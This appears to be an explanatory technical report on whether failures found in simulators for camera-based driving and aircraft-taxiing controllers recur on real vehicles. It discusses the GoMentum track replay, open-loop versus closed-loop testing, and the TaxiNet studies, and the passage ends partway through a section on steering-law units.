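# Do simulated failures and guarantees of camera-based controllers hold on real vehicles?

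## What it means for a simulated failure to transfer

A learned vision controller uses a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands, or into the position estimates used for steering. Such controllers keep cars in their lanes, and researchers have built others that keep taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Developers test them mostly in simulators, which generate the images the camera would record and compute how the vehicle would move. A simulator can reveal hundreds of failures, or serve as the basis for a mathematical proof that none exists, before anyone drives the real vehicle. Experiments are needed to find out whether these results hold for a real camera on a real vehicle. The first such experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers have added substantially to that work in 2025 and 2026.

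The controller works in a loop. The camera takes an image, and the network converts it into a steering angle, or into an estimate such as the car's distance from the lane centre, which a conventional control program then turns into a steering angle. The vehicle moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position. Each network output therefore helps determine the next input. A closed-loop test preserves this feedback.

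The main reasons to search this loop in a simulator are the cost and danger of road testing. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a survey of 235 studies, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence, and the drives would expose other road users to the failures testers are looking for. In a simulator, testers can repeat a rare and dangerous situation at will and run many copies of it in parallel.

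### Counterexamples and safety margins

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal description. The tester chooses a sequence of disturbances x, which are the conditions around the vehicle that the tester can vary, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how low the sun is. The simulator maps x to a trajectory f(x), a record of what happened at each time step. Falsification is the automated search of the simulator's parameters for an x whose trajectory violates a safety requirement ψ. Any such x is a simulated counterexample.

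Blind search wastes most of its runs when failures are rare, so falsification tools use a number that tells near misses from comfortable passes. This is the safety margin, which the technical papers call robustness and write as ρ: how far a run stays from breaking the requirement, with a negative value when it does break it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a requirement simple enough to work out by hand. At every moment of the run, the distance d(t) between the centre of the car and the centre of a pedestrian must exceed 2.5 metres, which gives

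ρ = min d(t) − 2.5 m,

where the minimum runs over the whole test. If the closest approach is 4 metres, the margin is 1.5 metres; if it is 2.2 metres, the margin is −0.3 metres. These numbers give the search a direction, since it can favour conditions that lower the margin long before any run has failed.

A negative margin does not necessarily mean a crash. In Fremont and colleagues' car, the front bumper was 2.1 metres from the centre and the side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian 2.2 metres from the centre could be almost touching the bumper or about a metre from the door. A failure is always a violation of a particular requirement, so simulator and vehicle results are comparable only if both use the same requirement and measure it in the same way.

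A simulator can produce two kinds of claim. The first is that the controller fails under conditions x, which a tester can check by recreating x with the real vehicle. The second is that the controller is safe over a whole range of conditions, which a few drives cannot establish. A search that finds no counterexample raises confidence, but as Corso and colleagues note, proving the absence of failures by sampling could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. Formal verification can supply a proof where the system is simple enough, but the proof is about a mathematical model of the camera and vehicle. It remains valid whatever happens on the road, but the assumption that the model describes the road may be wrong.

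Suppose the distance d(t) on the real road never differs from its simulated value by more than δ. Then the real margin lies within δ of the simulated one. A simulated pass with a margin of 1.5 metres remains a pass if δ is below 1.5 metres, and a simulated failure with a margin of −0.3 metres is certain to recur only if δ is below 0.3 metres. A tester can check a single failure without knowing δ by running that case on the real vehicle, but showing that the safe range transfers requires a bound δ that holds for every condition in the range.

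Testing whether even a single simulated failure transfers usually takes several runs, because starting positions and timing shift slightly between them. In the pedestrian track test by Fremont and colleagues, the same case could end safely on one run and unsafely on another. A simulated failure often recurs on only some runs, which a yes-or-no result doesn't show.

### Four outcomes and two rates

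Running the same conditions in the simulator and on the vehicle has four possible outcomes.

| | Fails on the real vehicle | Safe on the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Fails in both (a) | False alarm (b) |
| **Safe in simulation** | Missed failure (c) | Safe in both (d) |

Lambertenghi and colleagues observe in their survey that a false alarm leads engineers to pursue defects in the simulator instead of the controller. A missed failure creates false confidence. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both in matched tests on a small model car.

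The letters a, b, c and d stand for the number of cases in each cell. Precision, a/(a + b), is the share of simulated failures that are real, and recall, a/(a + c), is the share of real failures that the simulator finds. They are easy to confuse because "most of the simulated failures were real" sounds like "the simulator finds most of the failures".

Testers can infer little about the second rate from the first. In an invented example, a simulator runs 1,000 sets of conditions and the controller fails in 20. The testers try those 20 on a track, and the controller fails in 12, so 60% of the simulated failures are real. They don't test the other 980. If the real vehicle would fail in 1% of those, the simulator has missed about 10 failures and found 12 of 22, or 55%. If it would fail in 5%, the simulator has missed 49 and found 12 of 61, or 20%. The track results are the same in both cases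 because testing only the simulated failures fills only the top row of the table, and calculating the second rate also requires the bottom-left number.

Adding a few simulated passes to the track programme helps only a little. Even if thirty randomly chosen passes all stay safe on the track, the failure rate could still be nearly one in ten at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean more than 90 missed failures among 980 conditions. Fremont and colleagues did include simulated passes, but they ran seven cases in all and picked every one from the simulator's results. To estimate the second rate properly, testers must either choose conditions without regard to the simulated result or sample enough simulated passes to catch rare failures. Some real failures will still go undetected because they depend on something the simulator has no parameter for.

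### Where simulator and vehicle differ

The reality gap is any difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart. Researchers have named two parts of it. The perception gap is the difference in sensor data. A rendered image lacks the noise, glare and texture of a photograph, or has them in the wrong places. The actuation gap is the difference in how the vehicle responds to commands, since real steering has slack and real tyres slip in ways that a simple motion model omits.

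Other differences, such as timing, don't fit neatly under either name. If the car's computer takes 50 milliseconds longer per image than the simulation did, a car at 30 km/h travels an extra 40 centimetres before it acts on what the camera recorded. Initial conditions can also differ, and Fremont and colleagues mention satellite-positioning error, which can start the car from a slightly different spot. Other road users may move differently too, because a simulated pedestrian follows a script or a behavioural model, while a dummy on a track depends on the mechanism that sets it moving.

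Testers can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. In software-in-the-loop testing, the sensors, vehicle and surroundings are all simulated, so every part of the gap is present. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves, usually across an empty floor or track, but a simulator generates its sensor data from its measured position. This removes most of the actuation gap and leaves the perception gap. In mixed reality, the real vehicle uses real sensor data, but software inserts virtual objects into it, such as an obstacle that would be dangerous to hit, so the images are artificial only where those objects appear. In the last stage, the real vehicle moves among real objects. In component-by-component experiments, testers run the same test in two set-ups that differ in a single part, which can show whether that part changes the outcome.

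Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that these labels do not specify which components are real, and that two laboratories may mean different things by "vehicle-in-the-loop". They instead record six components separately: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization (the estimate of the vehicle's own position), actuation, and the computer and software in control. A physical test on a scale car tests only that car, so transfer to a full-size vehicle needs separate evidence.

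### Why errors on single images do not predict failure

A much easier way to test the network is to give it images from a recorded human drive, one at a time, and compare its steering angle with the human's. Researchers call this offline, open-loop or model-level testing. It needs no vehicle model, but it poorly predicts how the network will behave in a closed loop, where its steering affects the next image it receives.

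The main reason is that every image in the recording comes from a position the human driver reached, so the network's own errors never move the camera. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case for a controller that learns by imitation. If the controller errs with probability ε per step in the situations the human met, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the human's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, each of the T steps carries a chance ε of a first mistake, which may put the vehicle in situations absent from the training data, where the controller may keep erring for up to T more steps. At 20 images a second, ten seconds of driving is 200 steps. With ε at 0.001, one would naively expect 0.2 mistakes, but the bound allows 40.

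The total loss does grow with T² in some problems, but it need not in driving, because a controller that steers back after a small error stops the accumulation. Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller bound, uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the human takes over immediately afterwards. This bound applies only when ε is measured in the situations the controller itself reaches, which an ordinary recording does not contain.

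Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared single-image and closed-loop testing of three public steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. In single-image testing, they flagged a scenario if the average steering error reached 2.5 degrees. In closed loop, they counted a failure if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre. They matched the thresholds by calculating that a 2.5-degree error carries a car at 30 km/h one metre off course in 2.7 seconds. Both tests took place in the simulator, so the reality gap doesn't affect the comparison, but the counts can be used to calculate the same two rates, with single-image testing as the less demanding substitute for closed-loop testing.

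| Network | Flagged scenarios that failed in closed loop | Closed-loop failures that single-image testing flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 of 37 (97%) | 36 of 76 (47%) |
| Chauffeur | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 72 (21%) |
| Komanda | 23 of 24 (96%) | 23 of 76 (30%) |

The first column alone makes single-image testing look better than it is. In one scenario that passed the single-image test, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which single-image testing could replace closed-loop testing. Their best rule for predicting when the two would agree was right 71% of the time.

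Those networks are old, but much newer ones show the same pattern. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that plan a path from camera images. On single recorded frames, four of the models planned acceptable turns in 86 to 95% of cases. The same models completed only 9 to 68% of turns when they drove by themselves in three closed-loop simulators, even though the rule for success was more lenient. Small heading errors inside the junction caused many of the failures. When Gao and colleagues corrected the heading of the plans, typically by less than two degrees, 36 of 71 failed turns finished without incident, compared with 3 when the same correction was applied with a random sign. Results also varied widely between simulators. One model completed 68% of turns in one and 9% in another. The two contained different turns, but the gap is still large enough to be a concern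 for anyone who relies on a single simulator.

Better single-plan scores narrow the discrepancy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published rankings. Across seven methods, distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop driving score, where −1 would mean that smaller error always went with better driving. A newer score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks each plan for collisions, road departures and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. However, one very cautious system ranked third on this score but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving slowly. The four models in Gao and colleagues' comparison were also within about three points of one another on a later version of the score. The score seems useful for separating weak systems from strong ones overall,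 but much less useful for predicting which strong system will fail at a junction.

Accumulating error is only part of the explanation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that comparison with a recording can penalise a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one, and that recorded traffic does not react. It also notes that closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator's dynamics. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a paper on adapting released driving models to new vehicles, reports that earlier work found gains in score that reverse when the interface for executing the plans changes.

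Agreement on steering angles for individual images is weak evidence that a simulator will reproduce a vehicle's failures. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences to real ones, found average differences in steering error below 2.5 degrees, and concluded that simulated images could replace real ones for testing. But in *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found that trajectories differed appreciably between a simulator and a 1:16 scale car, even though the steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable.

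## Replaying simulated failures on a full-size test track

The most direct way to find out whether a simulated failure also happens in reality is to stage it on a closed track with a full-size car. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020, in what remains the best-known experiment of its kind. The team came from the University of California, the American Automobile Association's branch for Northern California, and LG Electronics, whose simulator they used. Other researchers had already compared a car's performance in simulation, in mixed reality and on a closed track, but they had used standard tests. Fremont's team instead found their tests through an automated search in the simulator. They wanted to know whether cases that were unsafe in simulation would also be unsafe on the track, and how closely the real car's motion would match the simulated motion.

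### From 1,294 simulations to seven track tests

The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California, which has 19 miles of road and 48 intersections. The team built a digital twin of one of its urban areas from camera images, position data and LiDAR scans, which they collected by driving around. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. The team turned these points into a surface detailed enough to include the bumps and cracks in the road, then covered it with textures made from tens of thousands of photographs. The real and simulated cars used the same detailed map of lanes and signs.

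Both cars also ran the same driving software, Apollo 3.5, an open-source system from Baidu. This was possible because the simulator sends sensor data to the software and accepts its commands just as a real car does (*LGSVL Simulator*, 2020).

In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses its path, stops partway and then walks on. The team fixed both starting positions and the walking speed, 1 metre per second, which left three parameters:

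- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, from 7 to 15 seconds;
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, from 4 to 7 metres;
- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds.

The falsification tool drew values at random from these ranges and simulated 1,294 cases. About 2%, or roughly 26, broke the requirement that the centres of the car and pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Most of the failures formed a cluster with fairly early starts and short first walks. Others had late starts, but these were harder to reproduce with the track equipment, so the team took its failure cases only from the cluster.

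The researchers chose seven cases by looking at plots of the results. Two were simulated failures (F1 and F2). Three were "marginal" passes (M1 to M3), which met the requirement but had parameter values close to those of failures. Two were "robustly safe" passes (S1 and S2), surrounded by other passes. The labels describe a case's neighbours rather than its own safety margin, and M3 had a larger simulated margin than S1.

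### Results of the 23 track runs

The test car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ hybrid with computer-controlled steering and pedals, a LiDAR scanner, three cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. The pedestrian was a jointed dummy designed to look like a person to the car's sensors. A motor pulled it across the road on a platform. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half-day for about 25 runs. If failures on the track were as rare as in the simulator, 25 runs with randomly chosen parameters would produce an average of 0.5 failures, so choosing the cases well can help a lot.

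The table gives the safety margin in metres for each simulated case and for every track run of that case.

| Test | Start delay (s) | Walk before stopping (m) | Hesitation (s) | Simulated margin | Margins on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 |
| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 |
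| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 |
| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 |

Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe. In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. Fourteen of the fifteen runs of the other tests were safe. The exception was the first run of M3, a very near miss in which the two centres came within 1.94 metres of each other, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

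Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe simulated test cases were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of safe ones were also safe there. These percentages are of track runs, not test cases. Only two cases were unsafe in simulation, and each was unsafe in some track runs and safe in others.

With so few runs, both rates are very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 24 to 91% for 5 out of 8, and about 68 to 99.8% for 14 out of 15. These intervals are too narrow because the calculation assumes independent runs. Runs of the same test had the same planned timing, and all 23 runs used the same corner, car and software version.

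The same issue affects how strongly the experiment supports using the simulator to predict danger. If the 23 runs were independent and the simulated result had no bearing on the track result, a split as uneven as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would occur less than 1% of the time. The evidence is much weaker when counted by test instead of by run. Three of the seven tests had at least one unsafe run, including both simulated failures. Two tests picked at random from the seven would both be among those three one time in seven. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

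In 17 of the 23 runs, the margin was larger on the track than in simulation, so the real car usually kept farther from the pedestrian. But it sometimes came much closer, by 3.9 metres in the first run of M3 and 2.7 metres in the first run of S1. All seven simulated margins were smaller than 3.9 metres, so an error bound wide enough to cover just these 23 runs would not have guaranteed a single pass. A larger simulated margin also did not mean a safer test, since M3, the only simulated pass that failed on the track, had the second-largest simulated margin of the seven.

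### What share of real failures would the simulator find?

The five unsafe runs out of eight give an estimate of precision. Recall, the share of real failures found, also depends on how often simulated passes fail on the track. Let p be the track failure rate of cases that fail in simulation, and q the track failure rate of cases that pass. Since 2% of random cases failed in simulation,

recall = 0.02p / (0.02p + 0.98q).

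Substituting the track results, p = 5/8 and q = 1/15, gives 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0653), or about 16%. On this calculation, a simulator would miss about five out of six real failures even if most of the failures it predicted were real.

The 16% figure is not reliable, however, because the fifteen runs of simulated passes were not a random sample of all simulated passes. Ten of them, including the one that failed, were runs of marginal tests, which the team had chosen because they were close to failures. If marginal cases are a small part of the whole, q depends mainly on how often robustly safe cases fail, and none of the five runs of those cases failed. The exact 95% interval for that failure rate runs from 0 to 52%. Even if one in ten runs of robustly safe cases failed, all five would still pass 59% of the time. One of the five, the first run of S1, met the requirement by only 29 centimetres.

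Suppose that one in twenty simulated passes is marginal (an invented figure) and that marginal cases fail on one run in ten, as they did on the track.

| Assumed track failure rate of robustly safe cases | Share of real failures the simulator would find |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 11% |

The track results are compatible with every row. The value of p is also uncertain, because it comes from two cases in one cluster of failures and the team never tried the late-start failures on the track.

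A better estimate would need track runs of randomly chosen simulated passes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for this kind of statistics and proposes models of the probability of failure per scenario. Estimating such a probability by sampling requires a defined population of scenarios, a known way of drawing from it, and many runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail on the track, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure. At the GoMentum team's pace, those runs would take eight people twelve half-days of driving, not counting set-up.

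### Why the track runs differed from the simulations

Triggering the dummy was one source of error. The team planned to start it when the car reached a set distance, but the equipment didn't support this, and starting it by hand at an estimated distance was inaccurate. So they redefined the scenario in terms of time. Someone started a countdown when the car began to move and triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. This was more accurate but still left room for error. At 20 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in half a second, which is more than the simulated margin in four of the seven tests.

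A perfectly timed countdown can also start the dummy when the car is in the wrong place, because the real car may pull away more slowly than the simulated one. Triggering the dummy by the car's position would at least avoid this problem.

To separate such errors from faults in the simulator, the team used the track recordings to work out when and how the dummy had actually moved in the four runs with accurate position logs. They put those values into the simulator and ran each case five more times. Ideally, the simulated car would then have matched the real car's path and timing.

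They compared the trajectories with a measure called the Skorokhod distance, which takes both position and timing into account. Let x(t) and y(t) be the positions of the two cars at time t, and let r be a retiming, a rule that stretches or compresses the clock of the second recording to line it up with the first. The distance is

D(x, y) = inf over r of max( sup |r(t) − t|, sup ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ ).

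The first term inside the brackets is the largest shift in time, in seconds, and the second is the largest remaining separation, in metres. A retiming's score is the larger of the two, and the distance is the lowest score over all retimings. Two recordings have a distance of 1 if they are identical except for a one-metre difference at one point, or if they differ only by a one-second shift throughout.

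The team also used dynamic time warping, which likewise aligns the two recordings but averages the distance between them over the whole drive, so a brief deviation has little effect on the result.

| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, among simulations | Average separation, track to simulation | Average separation, among simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
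| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (the collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

(None of the seven tests is called S3, so the second label is probably a misprint.)

Once the recordings were lined up, the real and simulated cars were about a metre apart on average, but at the worst point they differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The cars could have taken similar paths at different times, for example if one waited several seconds longer for the pedestrian, but the published figures don't show whether time or position was responsible. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough to produce similar behaviour but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

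Quantifying the difference was itself a step forward. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) wrote in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* that experts still commonly judged a simulation by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by hand. The three researchers considered this too subjective to serve as evidence of safety.

Fremont and colleagues identified some of the causes. In the simulator, Apollo would not start from the real car's exact position, so they had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope. Differences in the LiDAR data, the rendered images and the speed of the computers may also have contributed, but the team could not measure their effects separately.

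The five simulations in each group had identical settings, but they also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 on the Skorokhod measure. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two, which did not synchronise them. This casts some doubt on the original labels, since F1 counted as a simulated failure for breaking the requirement by 27 centimetres, and another simulation with the same settings might have been safe. Some of the disagreement between simulator and track may therefore come from variation between simulations. Fremont and colleagues suggest favouring cases whose results vary little between simulations, since these are more likely to recur on the track. For the repeated simulations they published the distances between trajectories but no safety margins, so it is unclear whether the simulated car would have hit the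 pedestrian again.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed the recordings from the six unsafe track runs in Apollo's visualisation tool to form hypotheses about what had gone wrong. They attributed four of the runs to planning, with Apollo repeatedly switching between giving way to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. They attributed the first run of F2 to Apollo wrongly predicting that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and the collision to Apollo failing to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

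The first two runs of F1 were both unsafe, apparently because of a detection failure in one and indecisive planning in the other. A simulation and a track run of the same case can likewise fail for different reasons. The published diagnoses cover only the track runs, so it isn't known whether any of the five matching failures had the same cause in the simulator. If the causes differ, an engineer who uses the simulator to fix the fault might remove the simulated failure but not the real one.

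### The car detected obstacles with LiDAR

The GoMentum experiment provides only weak evidence about learned vision controllers. The Lincoln carried three cameras, but Apollo's neural networks detected obstacles using LiDAR data. How the pedestrian looked on camera, and how realistically the simulator rendered that, therefore had little influence on whether the car detected the pedestrian.

LiDAR and cameras also pose different problems for a simulator. A simulated LiDAR scan has to reproduce distances and point density. Fremont and colleagues list density as a possible source of error because their simulated scans had fewer points than real ones. A simulated photograph has to reproduce colour, texture, shadow and glare, any of which can change what a network detects. The experiment can't show whether a camera-based car would have matched its simulation less well at GoMentum or failed more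 consistently both in simulation and on the track.

Only one of the six unsafe runs had a diagnosed perception fault, and the other five came from decisions that Apollo made after detecting the pedestrian. The experiment mainly supports the claim that a simulator can help find situations in which planning software behaves dangerously. That finding doesn't carry over to a controller that steers directly from images.

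### The search for a camera-based replay

No paper posted to the preprint server arXiv up to late 2026 appears to report a camera-based equivalent, in which a team finds failures of a learned vision controller in a simulator and then replays them with a full-size car and physical obstacles. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that full-size replays of any kind are rare. Of its 235 studies, 76 used a full-size vehicle, most often to examine how the vehicle moves or how the driving system behaves. Camera perception was the subject of 56 studies, but 30 of these reported no physical equipment. Of the 26 studies listed in the survey's tables as measuring collision rates, only six used a full-size vehicle. One of the six is the GoMentum experiment, and at least three of the others placed a real vehicle in a partly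 virtual environment. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs with a full table of passes and failures.

Virtual road users are popular because a car can hit them without damage. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) tested a real car with virtual jaywalkers and obstacles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) used simulated traffic at the Mcity track in Michigan and gave the driving software the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the test bypassed perception.

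The closest recent work with cameras comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested how well five image-recognition networks detect a stop sign in a simulator under different weather and lighting, and with the sign partly covered. They judged the networks by whether they recognised the sign early enough for the car to stop. For a car travelling at s km/h with a reaction time of r seconds and a road friction coefficient f, they calculated the stopping distance in metres as

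s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f).

At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The networks passed if their average confidence that a stop sign was present reached a set threshold before the car came within that distance of the sign. Recognising the sign at 40 metres would therefore be early enough on the dry road but too late on the wet one.

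Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect on detection. Vassilev and colleagues then compared their findings with recordings from a real test vehicle, but only qualitatively, and the networks did not control that vehicle. Their comparison can show whether the same conditions make a sign harder to detect in real images. A closed-loop test would be needed to show whether a car relying on those networks would run the stop sign.

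## Aircraft taxiing from simulator findings to real runways

Research on taxiing aircraft fills part of the gap left by the GoMentum experiment because it studies neural networks that steer from camera images alone. The best-studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A camera on the right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line (cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the centre line (heading error). A hand-written control program turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

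Researchers have found many conditions under which TaxiNet and similar systems break such requirements in a simulator, and companies have taxied real aircraft automatically. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether a failure found in the simulator also happens on a real runway.

### Failures in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the falsification toolkit VerifAI to test TaxiNet in closed loop in the flight simulator X-Plane. Daniel Fremont also led the GoMentum study, but the TaxiNet work was a separate project with Boeing.

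They varied six things: the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its initial heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres to either side of the centre line and point up to 30 degrees away from it, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm. Since many runs began outside the 1.5-metre limit, the team relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. The safety margin for this requirement works out as

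ρ = 1.5 m − max |cross-track error|,

where the maximum runs over the last 20 seconds.

In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. These figures don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service, because a taxiing aircraft would rarely start 8 metres off the line or pointing 30 degrees away from it. The runs used a copy of TaxiNet that the Berkeley members of the team trained with Boeing's training settings. Boeing's own version behaved qualitatively the same way.

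To find out which component was at fault, the team reran the failed simulations using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of TaxiNet's estimates. Every run then met the requirement. The steering program could therefore handle all of these starting conditions, and errors in TaxiNet's estimates had caused the failures, at least in X-Plane.

Plots of the margin against each condition pointed to several causes. TaxiNet did consistently badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where the median margin fell as low as −32 metres. Another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the intersection hid both the centre line and the edge markings.

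The third cause, apparently the aircraft's own shadow, was harder to spot. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet tracked the centre line well at noon but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, although the runway was still bright. At 2 pm it did better under dark cloud than under a clear sky. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with X-Plane's shadows switched off, an experiment nobody could do outdoors, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is strong evidence that shadows caused the problem in the simulator.

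The team argued that shadows and intersections could easily cause failures in the real world, unlike the tiny pixel changes used in many attacks on neural networks. This is plausible because real aircraft cast shadows and real runways cross, but whether a real shadow would cause an error depends on how dark and sharp it appears in a real camera's images. The simulator tests may also have missed failures. The team originally added tyre marks to the simulated runway but removed them after finding that they had a negligible effect. Real rubber deposits may look different enough to matter.

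### What retraining fixed

The team then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, but from a wider range of conditions.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

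The first two new versions no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but the intersection remained a problem. Giving the intersection extra weight in the training set mostly kept the aircraft on the runway there, but still typically several metres from the centre line. Performance on the rest of the runway got worse.

Adding failure cases to an existing training set did not work well either. The team took the network trained on randomly drawn conditions and continued its training with 20% more images. Extra images from the same general mix raised the share of successful runs from 82% to 85%, but extra images showing only the intersection lowered it to 73%.

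Fremont, Chiu and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never intended for deployment. Both the new training images and the tests came from X-Plane, so the improvement shows that the network learned to handle X-Plane's shadows, which may or may not help with real ones.

### NASA's tests of a similar system

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, reports the same afternoon problem, found by a different method. The NASA team studied a centre-line tracker with the same basic design as TaxiNet: a wing camera, a network estimating the two errors, and a simple steering program. Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so the team wanted to learn as much as possible from few runs. Their software fits a statistical model that uses the test conditions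 to predict the aircraft's largest deviation. It then chooses further conditions to simulate, favouring those near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs, and updates the model with the results.

The chance of a successful run was high from about 9 am to 1 pm and then dropped sharply, which the team attributed to the wing's shadow. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centre line, a much looser limit than Boeing's 1.5 metres.

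The two studies are less independent than they look, because both used X-Plane and one of the NASA paper's authors worked at Boeing Research & Technology. If X-Plane draws shadows too dark or too sharp, both studies would share the error.

The failures may also have been due more to the training images than to shadows themselves. The NASA team's network was trained on images from 9 am, before the shadow appears. In the Boeing study, training on images from the whole day removed the dependence on time. A network trained on real images might therefore avoid this weakness if the images covered every hour of daylight, but might well have it if they were all taken in the morning.

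He and colleagues also simulated faults in the camera itself. Images that were too bright or had too little contrast could send the aircraft off the runway, usually to the left. The team also placed a small black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could cause a large deviation. One run was counted as unsuccessful because the simulated aircraft had run out of fuel and stayed where it was, which had nothing to do with the camera. An automated search can easily report such a case as a controller failure unless someone looks at the recording.

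### How a small heading error moves the aircraft sideways

An open research replica makes it possible to calculate how large an error the network can make before the aircraft breaks the 1.5-metre limit. The replica is a separate system from Boeing's, with its own network and steering law, so the results are only illustrative. Stanford researchers developed it for a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give its steering law as

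φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle, p is the estimated offset from the centre line and θ is the estimated heading error.

The paper gives offsets in metres and headings in degrees but doesn't state units for the control law. For an offset of 8 metres, the law gives a steering angle of 5.9, which is reasonable in degrees but in radians would be nearly a full turn of the wheel about its vertical axis. So the first coefficient must be in degrees of steering per metre of offset, and the second in degrees of steering per degree of heading.

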